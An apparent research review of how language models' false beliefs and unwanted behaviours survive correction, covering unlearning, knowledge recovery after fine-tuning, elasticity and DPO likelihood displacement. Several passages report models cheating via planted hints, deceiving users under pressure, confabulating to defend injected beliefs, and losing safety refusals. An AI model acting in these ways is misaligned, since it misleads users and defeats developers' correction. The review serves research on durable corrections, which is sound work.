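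A falsehood that remains in a model's reasoning can affect its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that final answers depended mainly on the last line of the reasoning, and that a wrong conclusion there often overrode the evidence the model had been given. Questioning the falsehood during reasoning may not help much. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models working on visual puzzles questioned a wrong early belief in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. That belief came from misreading the puzzle, not from training.

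*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) has the closest example of a model correcting its answer while keeping the false belief. Ou gave models a false belief about what a user had asked for, such as a poem in French. When a later message specifically named the real request, one model wrote what the user wanted, but in its reasoning it still treated the false request as genuine and the correction as the user changing their mind.

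This part of the study reports one representative response from a single model for each kind of request. In most of Ou's other tests, the output didn't recover at all, even when the prompt named the true topic. The belief was about a single conversation and didn't come from training. The example shows that a model can give both a right answer and a false account of the facts, but it doesn't show how often training would produce that combination.

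### Findings from retracted papers

Retracted papers offer a test outside the laboratory, though most of the evidence lacks good comparisons. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 61 claims from well-known retracted papers, asking ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. None of the model's 6,510 assessments of retracted or otherwise questionable papers mentioned a retraction.

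A retracted claim isn't necessarily false, and the researchers had no matching set of claims from sound papers. But at least one of the claims was certainly wrong. It named a species as the earliest known cheetah based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery.

Other studies found that some chatbots use retracted work. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which used 93 questions about stem-cell research, ChatGPT-4o based its answers on retracted papers 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, the best of nine tools, ChatGPT 5, correctly handled 8 of 15 retracted papers.

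Like some scientists who cite retracted papers, the models may never have learned about the retractions, so these results don't show that a correction failed. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this with three open-weight models. Given titles and abstracts, the models classified 82 to 88% of 161 well-known retracted papers as not retracted. They produced only 28 false positives in their answers about 34,070 other papers, so they had learned about a minority of the retractions. A test for continued influence would need to check whether a model still relies on findings from the papers it correctly identifies as retracted.

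Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, ran a more controlled test of removal. They took 141 claims from 91 retracted papers and wrote two differently worded sets of questions about them. They used one set to train a model to unlearn the claims and the other to test whether the effect carried over to new wording.

Training OLMo-3-7B on the first set reduced the share of its answers that exactly matched the retracted claims from 87.9% to 44.6% on that set, but only from 84.6% to 78.5% on the second. Training it on the second set instead had a much larger effect on the untrained set, where matching answers fell to 54.9%. Another method made Llama-3-8B lose the answers to both sets, but its score on a broad test of knowledge also fell, from 64.8% to 51.1%.

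Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly suppress particular wordings of a claim. In their results, corrections carried over less than a developer would want, even between questions about the same claim. The experiment didn't test whether the retracted claims still affected tasks like writing a literature review or recommending a treatment, which are even less similar to the trained questions.

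## Can later training bring a removed belief back?

Developers usually keep training a model after correcting it, and customers fine-tune it for their own purposes. Unlearned knowledge can return during this later training, even when none of the new text states it. A model can't learn a fact from text that neither contains nor implies it, so the fact must have stayed in the weights, hidden by the unlearning. In most experiments where this happened, though, the knowledge returned partly or fully to its old level and did not rise above it.

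In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn some of their training pictures, using a wide range of methods, and accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. When they trained the classifiers further on only the remaining pictures, accuracy on the unlearned ones rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those pictures also labelled about half of them correctly, presumably because they resembled others it had seen, but further training left it at 50%. The classifiers that had unlearned the pictures must therefore have kept some information about them.

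That comparison is usually too expensive with large language models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided it by using facts that can't be guessed from one another. When they fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning on others. Their results also add to the evidence that implanted knowledge may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

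### Recovery in a small network

Researchers can watch the weights as removed knowledge returns if the network is small enough to inspect. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on rows of on-off switches. The networks had to recognise whether at least one of several groups of switches was entirely on. Each group stands for a piece of knowledge, and its pattern is visible in the weights.

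The researchers tested three ways of removing one group. Gradient ascent reversed the training on that group. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network further on the group, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one without any examples of the group. They then trained each network on the other groups only, and counted the removed group as recovered if the network recognised at least 80% of its examples within 60 passes through the data.

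| Method of removal | Runs that recovered after training on other groups | Median passes to relearn from the group's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 7 |
| Task vector | 83% | 10 |
| Distillation | 0% | 17 |

Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely changed the direction of the weights. On a scale where 0 means the same direction as before and 1 means an unrelated direction, the networks changed by these two methods scored 0.017 or less, while the distilled networks scored about 1.

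Kodama and colleagues also tested whether the weights had drifted back by luck. They compared two changes, d₀ (from the erased network to the original) and d (from the erased network to the further-trained one), and calculated how much of the second lay along the line of the first:

parallel fraction = length of the part of d along d₀ ÷ length of d

After training on unrelated groups, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00, so the weights moved almost entirely along the path of the erasure. The formula gives the same result whether they moved back or further away, but the recovered ability suggests that they mostly moved back. The researchers think the groups share features, so training on one helps restore another. They have not yet shown that the same thing happens in large models.

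The last column of the table suggests a different measure, which is how long a model takes to relearn something from direct examples. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes this as a test of unlearning. The relearning time means little without a comparison to a model that never knew the fact, since that model may also learn it quickly if the fact is easy.

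### Sentence form and topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the return of unlearned knowledge depends more on the form of the sentences in the new training text than on their topic. Researchers had thought that it returns mainly when the new text covers a related topic. The team used a version of Llama-2-7B trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. They tested whether the model could still give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date.

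After the unlearning, the researchers trained the model on one of two sets of questions. The same-topic set asked about the unlearned authors' birthplaces, awards and so on, but never asked for their names. The same-form set asked for the names of *other* authors, in wording like that of the test. The researchers measured the similarity between two sentences by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

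similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer sentence

The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-topic questions.

| Further training | After 11 steps | After 23 steps | After 35 steps | After 47 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same form | 20% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The same-topic questions contained the authors' names, but the model didn't produce them when tested. A model that had never learned about the ten authors stayed at 0% with either set, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned model's weights. The test covered only about ten names, so a difference of ten points may come from a single author.

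The likely reason is that nearly all the answers began with words like "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning lowered the probability of this opening more than that of the names. When they supplied the opening, the model completed it with the right name 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names made the opening probable again, and the model then went on to give the right names.

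This explanation also suggests rewording the questions in many ways before the unlearning, so that the model can't satisfy the training by suppressing one phrase. When the researchers did this, with enough unlearning, the names did not return even after training on the same-form questions. The model also kept more of what it knew about the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. A developer correcting the cake temperature might also train on many wordings, although this experiment only removed facts and didn't replace them.

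Yoon and colleagues also re-examined the evidence that text on a related topic restores more of what was removed than unrelated text does. An earlier benchmark had trained models more on some sets of text than on others. With equal amounts of training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and for questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the character. But the researchers recorded each model's best score at any point in the further training, which can make a recovery look larger than it was when scores fluctuate.

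### An opposing signal

Unlearning can also hide a fact by adding a signal that works against it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such signals in individual neurons, the small units that make up a model. They estimated a neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activity, h, by the rate at which the answer's probability, P, changes with that activity:

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

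A positive value means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative value means the opposite. Suppose some neurons in the cake model make "450" more likely, with a total influence of +10, while others make it less likely, with a total of −2. Erasing the belief would shrink the +10, whereas hiding it would leave the +10 unchanged and strengthen the −2 to −10. The model stops answering "450" either way, but if the belief is only hidden, any later training that weakens the opposing neurons can bring the answer back.

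Yang and colleagues compared the neurons before and after unlearning. With most methods, the opposing influence grew far more than the supporting influence shrank. They call the neurons behind the increased opposition "spurious unlearning neurons".

The researchers then checked whether the knowledge came back, using questions about celebrities with three possible answers. The unlearned models scored 0% at first. After training on 1,000 harmless instructions, versions of Llama-3.2 unlearned by six existing methods scored between 14 and 33%. Guessing would score 33%, so these models may only have stopped avoiding the right answer, though the researchers treat the increase as recovery. Guessing is a less likely explanation for a Qwen-2.5 model unlearned by gradient ascent, which reached 64%. Training on a tenth of the removed facts also gave stronger evidence of recovery. Versions of Llama unlearned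 by four of the six methods then scored between 48 and 68% on the *other* removed facts.

The researchers' own method penalises any growth in the opposing influence during unlearning. With it, Llama's score stayed between 13 and 15% after every kind of further training. This suggests more durable unlearning, but it doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a model that didn't know the answers should score higher by guessing.

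### Asking in another format

Hidden knowledge can also show up without further training, if someone asks for it in another way. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made Llama-3-8B unlearn facts about famous people and measured the probability of the correct answer in three formats. One method used questions and answers to train the model to refuse. Another applied gradient ascent to ordinary text about each person.

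| Model | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| After refusal training | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| After gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% |

Refusal training removed more than half of the probability of the right answer on plain questions, the format closest to its training examples, but hardly any on multiple choice. A multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so training that makes "1947" less likely as Stephen King's year of birth doesn't necessarily affect the letter "A" next to it. The percentages aren't fully comparable, because even a guessing model would put some probability on the right letter, but a model that still gives it 67% has clearly kept most of the knowledge.

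Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, made an even smaller change by only reordering the answer options. They used school science questions to test models that handle both images and text. After the reordering, the unlearned models correctly answered 25% of the questions they seemed to have forgotten. Models trained without those questions correctly answered only 6%, which is roughly the share to expect without the removed data.

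Retrained models are a useful standard because without the 6%, the researchers couldn't have told how much of the 25% was luck. But Khan and colleagues warn against treating a retrained model as a perfect standard. Its training data may still contain information related to what was removed, its behaviour depends on how the researchers trained it, and another equally valid retrained model might behave differently.

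An unlearned model can also move closer to a retrained model on one measure and farther from it on another. The researchers compared retrained models with 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retained questions. Of these, 132 were closer to the retrained model than the original had been in their scores on the forgotten and retained questions, but 159 were farther from it in their internal activity. Matching scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has become like one that never saw the data, though the 159 didn't necessarily keep the knowledge, since unlearning can disturb a model's activity in other ways.

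### Elasticity

Some researchers think fine-tuned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour because pretraining uses so much more data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "elasticity" for this tendency in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They studied alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, but correcting a belief also adds a small amount of training to a very large amount.

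The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Such a program can assign shorter codes to words it rates as more probable. The ideal code for a word with probability p has −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability one half gets a 1-bit code and a word with probability one eighth gets a 3-bit code. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by giving priority to the largest body of text.

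Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when a small new dataset joins the pretraining and alignment data. They conclude that the model's fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size, and compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

force ∝ size of dataset × change in the model's distance from that dataset

The "distance" is a standard measure of how much the model's predictions differ from the data. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The proof assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data and treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. The result is therefore better as a rough explanation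 than as a prediction.

The researchers looked for two effects, one of which was "resistance", meaning that a model is easier to train back toward an earlier version than forward toward a later one. They saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training back gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier versions' outputs may also have been slightly easier to predict.

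The researchers use "rebound" to mean that a model returns to its earlier behaviour faster after more alignment training. The behaviour need not become stronger than it would have been without that training. To test for rebound, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the model nearing its pretrained behaviour.

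The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. That fits the theory, but larger and better-trained models may simply learn faster from any examples. The second round of training also taught the unwanted behaviour directly, so its return is less surprising than that of the authors' names, which never appeared in the further training data.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that some examples did much more damage than others, typically those that called for a far larger change to the weights. Training on these examples left the models' predictions closer to the pretrained model's than training on more moderate examples did (a distance of 0.14 versus 0.18 in Qwen-2.5-7B). Leaving out the disruptive examples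 preserved more of the safety training. In some parts of the last layer, these examples also tended to push the weights back towards their pretrained values, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41) and absent from the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### How long does suppression last?

Even removing other information can partly undo an earlier removal. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, unlearn several categories of image one after another. Accuracy on each category dropped when they removed it, but partly recovered by the time they had removed the rest. They think the updates conflict, with one removal raising a weight that an earlier removal had lowered. Their method keeps a record of past updates and drops the parts that would cancel each other. A developer who corrects one falsehood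 at a time should therefore retest earlier corrections.

Refusal training seems particularly easy to undo. In the experiments with invented authors, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner than models trained by gradient ascent and a related method. But the refusal-trained models recovered nearly all the names within a few steps of further training, while the others recovered fewer.

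*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) compares how long different methods suppress bad behaviour. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to ordinary questions 29.5% of the time. They then suppressed this behaviour in several ways and resumed training on insecure code.

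Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers lowered the rate to 3.6%, but it rose to 9.6% after 500 more examples of insecure code and 17.4% after 6,000. The effect of reinforcement learning, which has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones, lasted longer. It lowered the rate to 0.75%, and the rate was only 3.2% after 18,000 examples. The researchers' own method, which lasted longest, used reinforcement learning but also started some answers partway through a bad response and rewarded the model for recovering. With this method, the rate stayed at or close to zero throughout.

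The researchers also trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B did this on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Suppression reduced the rate to 6.0% with fine-tuning, 6.3% with standard reinforcement learning and 1.7% with the researchers' method. After training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, the rates were 11.5%, 12.7% and 3.8%. Each rate had roughly doubled but was still far below 70.3%. A test right after suppression can therefore mislead developers about how well it will last. But these experiments tested behaviours, and beliefs may not fade or return in the same way.

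### A return is not a rebound

If later training brings a belief back to its old level, the belief had only been hidden. It has rebounded only if it ends up stronger than it would have been without the removal. No result in these studies clearly meets that standard, though three might appear to.

Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn facts about Harry Potter, then trained it on similar questions about other stories. Some of its scores were then higher than before the unlearning. But the model had not been trained as an assistant, and the new questions may have taught it to answer trivia questions better in general. The researchers compared it only with the original model. They would also need to train the original on the same questions, without any unlearning, to see whether it improved as much.

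Ji and colleagues report that models with more positive training scored worse after the negative training than models with less. If so, the extra suppression made the models more vulnerable to negative training, which is closer to a true rebound. But every model in this comparison had at least 1,000 positive examples, so the results don't show whether the models ended up worse than a model given only the negative training.

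In the study by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 71.9% to 79.1%. This happened during suppression, before any later training, and the model's accuracy without a hint also fell from 46.8% to 23.6%. The cheating rate counts only questions the model answers correctly without a hint, so the share of all questions on which it cheated fell from about 34% to 19%. After further training on harmless reasoning examples, the model recovered its accuracy and its cheating rate fell to 4.9%.

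Suppose later training on other subjects raised the corrected cake model's rate of false answers to direct questions from 5% to 60%. That would mean much of the old belief had survived the correction. But if an uncorrected copy gave the false answer 85% of the time after the same training, the correction would still be helping.

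## When one answer is suppressed, which others become more likely?

Suppressing an answer tends to raise the probability of whichever alternative was already most likely. If that alternative is a paraphrase of the falsehood, the model may keep making the same claim in different words. Training on a chosen replacement gives the developer more control, but it can also have side effects.

### The arithmetic of suppression

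Suppose a user asks how hot the oven should be for a cake. A model answers "450 °F" with a probability of 60%, "232 °C" (the same false figure in other units) with 25%, the true "350 °F" with 10%, and anything else with 5%. The model computes these probabilities from scores. It gives each possible answer a score, z, and converts the scores with a formula called the softmax:

probability of an answer = e^z ÷ (sum of e^z over all answers)

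Real models score one word or piece of a word at a time, but the arithmetic is the same.

The simplest way to suppress "450 °F" would be to lower its score and leave the other scores unchanged. The other answers would then keep the same proportions to one another. If "450 °F" fell to 1%, their combined probability would rise from 40% to 99%, so each would become about 2.5 times as likely. "232 °C" would reach 62% and "350 °F" 25%.

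Gradient ascent also changes the other scores. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the answer in the training text. Gradient ascent raises it, and changes each score in proportion to how fast the loss grows with that score. From the softmax formula, the loss for the false answer is

loss = −(score of the false answer) + log(sum of e^z over all answers)

The second term grows with each score at a rate equal to that answer's probability. The first term affects only the false answer. One step of size η therefore makes these changes:

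- the false answer's score falls by η × (1 − its probability)
- every other answer's score rises by η × its own probability

With a step size of 1, the score of "450 °F" falls by 0.40, while the scores of the other answers rise by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The table compares the results, with "anything else" as one answer.

| | 450 °F (false) | 232 °C (false) | 350 °F (true) | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
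| Before | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Only the score of 450 °F lowered | 1.0% | 61.9% | 24.8% | 12.4% |
| One step of gradient ascent | 45.4% | 36.2% | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| Five steps of gradient ascent | 0.4% | 93.4% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

After one step, the true answer has gained a little, but "232 °C" has gained more, so its score rises even faster at the next step. After five steps, "232 °C" has 93% of the probability, and the true answer has less than half its original probability. Together, the two false answers rise from 85% before the training to 94% after it, a rebound that in this example comes from the arithmetic alone. A developer who searched for "450" would think the training had almost completely worked, even though the model now gives the false temperature more often than before.

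The outcome depends on the starting probabilities, so the true answer would have gained the most if it had been the most likely alternative. The calculation also treats the scores as independent, whereas a real model computes them all from the same weights. Lowering "450 °F" might also lower "232 °C" if the model represents the two in similar ways, or it might disturb answers about roasting chicken. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that analyses single steps of gradient ascent in a simplified model, calls this concentration of probability the "squeezing effect". It notes that ordinary training has established guarantees about where it ends up, unlike many gradient ascent methods.

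### Paraphrases that gain

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, looked for the squeezing effect in language models that had learned facts about invented authors. They made the models unlearn a tenth of the questions and answers. Their methods included gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a version of gradient ascent that makes smaller changes once an answer has become much less likely.

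Gradient ascent left the models incoherent. In the published examples, they answered every question by repeating the word "always", even when asked which city the Acropolis is in. NPO left them fluent, but they often still gave the information they were supposed to unlearn. Before unlearning, a model answered that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

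The usual automated scores did not detect this. The probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of shared wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both drops suggest successful unlearning. The model that could only repeat "always" scored 0 on both measures, which looks like a perfect result.

To find out whether such paraphrases were common, the researchers sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. They had another language model judge how close each answer was in meaning to the one they wanted to remove. The most probable fifth were the closest. During gradient ascent, the probability of this group rose at first, then collapsed along with the model's abilities. During NPO, it rose and stayed up. The answers the model gave after NPO were almost as close in meaning to the ones the researchers wanted to remove as this group was, and much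 closer than the answers of a model retrained without the data about the unwanted authors.

The printed instructions for judging meaning are contradictory, because they define 5 out of 5 as both successful unlearning and an identical answer. Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their conference slides that a lower score means a closer match, but the judge may still have scored inconsistently. The published examples and the rise in the probability of the most likely answers don't depend on the judge.

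These results show displacement and residual influence, but not a rebound like the one in the cake example. The original model already gave the facts almost every time, so it had little room to give them more often.

Li and colleagues then tried suppressing the model's own likely answers along with the original one. One version of their method spreads the suppression over the most likely next words. The other samples whole answers from the model and unlearns those too. They compared both versions with five existing methods: NPO, a simplified variant of NPO, two forms of gradient ascent that also train on material to be kept, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted text.

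The version that samples whole answers had a higher combined score for forgetting and general ability than the best existing method in all nine combinations of model size and amount of text removed. Its lead was small, between 0.01 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the largest model and 10% of the material removed, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for a retrained model. With only 1% removed, it scored 0.49, well short of the retrained model's 0.62.

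In a test with the Harry Potter books, both versions reduced two measures of memory to zero. A model that had never trained on the books scored 0.14 and 0.30, so zero is lower than removing only the books' influence would produce. The models' score on knowledge they were supposed to keep also fell, from 0.69 to about 0.39.

It is unclear why the word-level version works. In the cake example, if the most likely words covered nearly all the probability, the version's recommended setting would raise the score of "232 °C" by about 0.20 in the first step instead of 0.25, and lower the score of "450 °F" by 0.32 instead of 0.40. This is the same as a smaller step of ordinary gradient ascent, and the paraphrase would still gain the most. But Li and colleagues measured a steady fall in the probability of likely alternatives, so something the arithmetic omits must have contributed, such as shared weights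 or the training on material to be kept.

The remedy can also replace one claim with a new false one. After the word-level version, the model said that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect", a claim nobody had taught it. Such a replacement may be acceptable when the aim is to hide private information, but not when it is to correct a false belief.

### Preference training can raise the opposite answer

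Displacement can also occur when training names a better answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to make models follow human preferences, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊ ÷ r₊) − log(p₋ ÷ r₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, r₊ and r₋ are their probabilities before training, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer drops from 40% to 20% and the rejected one from 30% to 1%. The loss falls because the preferred answer has gone from 1.3 times as likely as the rejected one to 20 times as likely. But the total probability of all other answers has risen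 from 30% to 79%.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and study where the lost probability goes. They asked models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After ordinary training on the preferred word, they applied DPO to a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

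| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | none listed |

In the last row, the probability went to the same word with different spacing or capitals, which is harmless. When the two words in the pair had similar meanings, much of the probability often went to their opposites.

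A model represents each word as a list of numbers and scores it by multiplying them by the matching numbers in its internal state and adding up the results. In a simplified example, the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (2, 0), "No" at (−2, 0) and "Never" at (−3, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes its internal state along the difference between them, (1, −1). This raises the score of "Yes" by 2 and lowers "No" by 2 and "Never" by 4. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. Because "No" and "Never" are both negative, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder happens to point towards agreement.

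Razin and colleagues found the same problem in training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests. They had two models each write two answers to every request, then used DPO to train them to favour refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. The training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell similarly on requests not used in training.

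When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar in the model's internal representations, the same method raised refusal rates, so further training in itself doesn't explain the fall. The fall is a clearer case of training that strengthened what it was meant to suppress than anything in the unlearning studies. But it concerned harmful behaviour, not a false belief, and the researchers don't suggest that it happens whenever developers use DPO, which often works well.

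Later work has tried to explain why both answers in a pair can lose probability. Developers intend DPO to keep the model close to its starting point across all possible answers. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the same loss also fits a weaker goal, which penalises drift only for the answers in the training pairs. If some other answer is at least as good as those in the pairs, the model that best meets this weaker goal gives every answer in the pairs at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. Their alternative loss pulls the model more strongly towards its starting point as the preferred answer loses probability. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

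*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to suppression of the rejected answer, which makes errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes a training method that avoids such regions. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability a rejected answer loses can shift to other unwanted answers that were already likely. In its experiment, the preferred answer became more likely, as intended, but so did an unwanted third answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can improve equally on the training goal while redistributing probability in very different ways. A developer therefore can't tell from a falling loss which answers have become more likely.

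Calculations for a single training step may also poorly predict the effect of a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the answers a model gave at the end of training, then measured whether the suppression part of the training moved the model towards those answers at earlier stages. With NPO, which only suppresses, it did so at every stage they checked. With DPO, suppression had no clear effect on prompts like those in training. On related but different prompts, it pushed the model away from its final answers early on and towards them only later. In two forms of reinforcement learning, suppression worked against the movement towards the final answers. The cake example is therefore most relevant to training that only suppresses.

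### Choosing the replacement

In correction training, the developer chooses which answer should become more likely. If the developer of the cake model takes one ordinary training step on "350 °F" instead of a step against "450 °F", the true answer's score rises by 0.90 and each other answer's score falls by that answer's probability. The true answer goes from 10% to 30%, and "450 °F" falls to 40%. The paraphrase "232 °C" also falls slightly, from 25% to 24%, even though the developer never mentioned it.

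This anchoring of the preferred answer also helps in preference training. Razin and colleagues found that adding ordinary training on the preferred refusals prevented the drop in refusal rates, but choosing dissimilar pairs raised the rates further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a form of DPO with the same addition and reported little decline in the preferred answers, but did not test whether they would have declined without it.

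Some unlearning methods train a model to give a vague answer when no true answer would be acceptable. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite each question about private information in several ways and write harmless answers. The new answer to a request for someone's email address was that fans could use "conventional electronic communication channels". The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these answers, along with general text and material the model was meant to retain, and compared it with models that had unlearned the information through gradient ascent or NPO.

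| Method | Private answers forgotten | Other answers retained | Fluency on private questions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 7% | 1.01 |
| NPO | 98% | 40% | 1.12 |
| Replacement answers | 85% | 74% | 4.94 |

The other methods appear to forget more, but the measure counts any answer that lacks the key details as forgotten, even nonsense. In one example, NPO changed only the domain of an email address, from "futuramail.es" to "futuromail.es". A test for the exact address would count this near-copy as forgotten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement answers, because Xu and colleagues also varied the questions and added general text.

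Another possible replacement is "I don't know". *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biological knowledge. As in the study by Ye and colleagues, models trained to refuse still did well on multiple-choice questions. One method, RMU, removed more of the knowledge, but models trained with it tended to invent answers. One made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks.

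Models trained by gradient ascent often chose "I don't know" when it was among the options, mostly because of its position in the list. They chose that option about as often when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California," but much less often when the researchers shuffled the options.

Even training on a true replacement answer can change behavior the developer didn't mean to change. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied models that know a fact but misstate it under pressure, for example when an instruction tells them to please a user who has guessed wrongly. Suppressing the false answers with NPO left much of this deception in place. Almost all of it disappeared when the models were trained to respond as they would without the pressure, but they also began to ignore harmless instructions and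 reveal secrets they were supposed to keep. The replacement answers came from prompts without those instructions, so the training taught the models to act as if the instructions weren't there.

The researchers then added a line to each replacement's reasoning acknowledging the pressure and declining to give in to it. They also trained the models on examples of following harmless instructions. Deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, while the models followed instructions and kept secrets as well as before. But ten steps of training on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception.

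### Unlearning refusals in one subject

Suppression can also spread to subjects that the training didn't cover. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make two models stop refusing requests in a single area, either cybersecurity or general safety. They then measured refusals in that area and six others, including bias, privacy and toxic language. The table gives results for three of the areas.

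| Model and training | Cybersecurity refusals | Safety refusals | Bias refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 67% | 94% | 96.5% |
| Refusals unlearned in cybersecurity | 6% | 64% | 94.5% |
| Refusals unlearned in safety | 10% | 37% | 39.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Refusals unlearned in cybersecurity | 10% | 91% | 94.5% |
| Refusals unlearned in safety | 13% | 18% | 62% |

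Unlearning refusals in safety had much wider effects than unlearning them in cybersecurity. The models had not broken down overall, since their scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a point or less. However, the researchers had deliberately stopped training before general knowledge suffered much.

The researchers tried to limit the damage by simultaneously training the models to keep refusing in the other areas. In the safety experiment, this brought Mistral's refusal rate back up to 69.5% in cybersecurity, slightly above its original level, but only to 56.5% in bias. Qwen's rate recovered to 55% in cybersecurity and 70% in bias, both well below its original levels.

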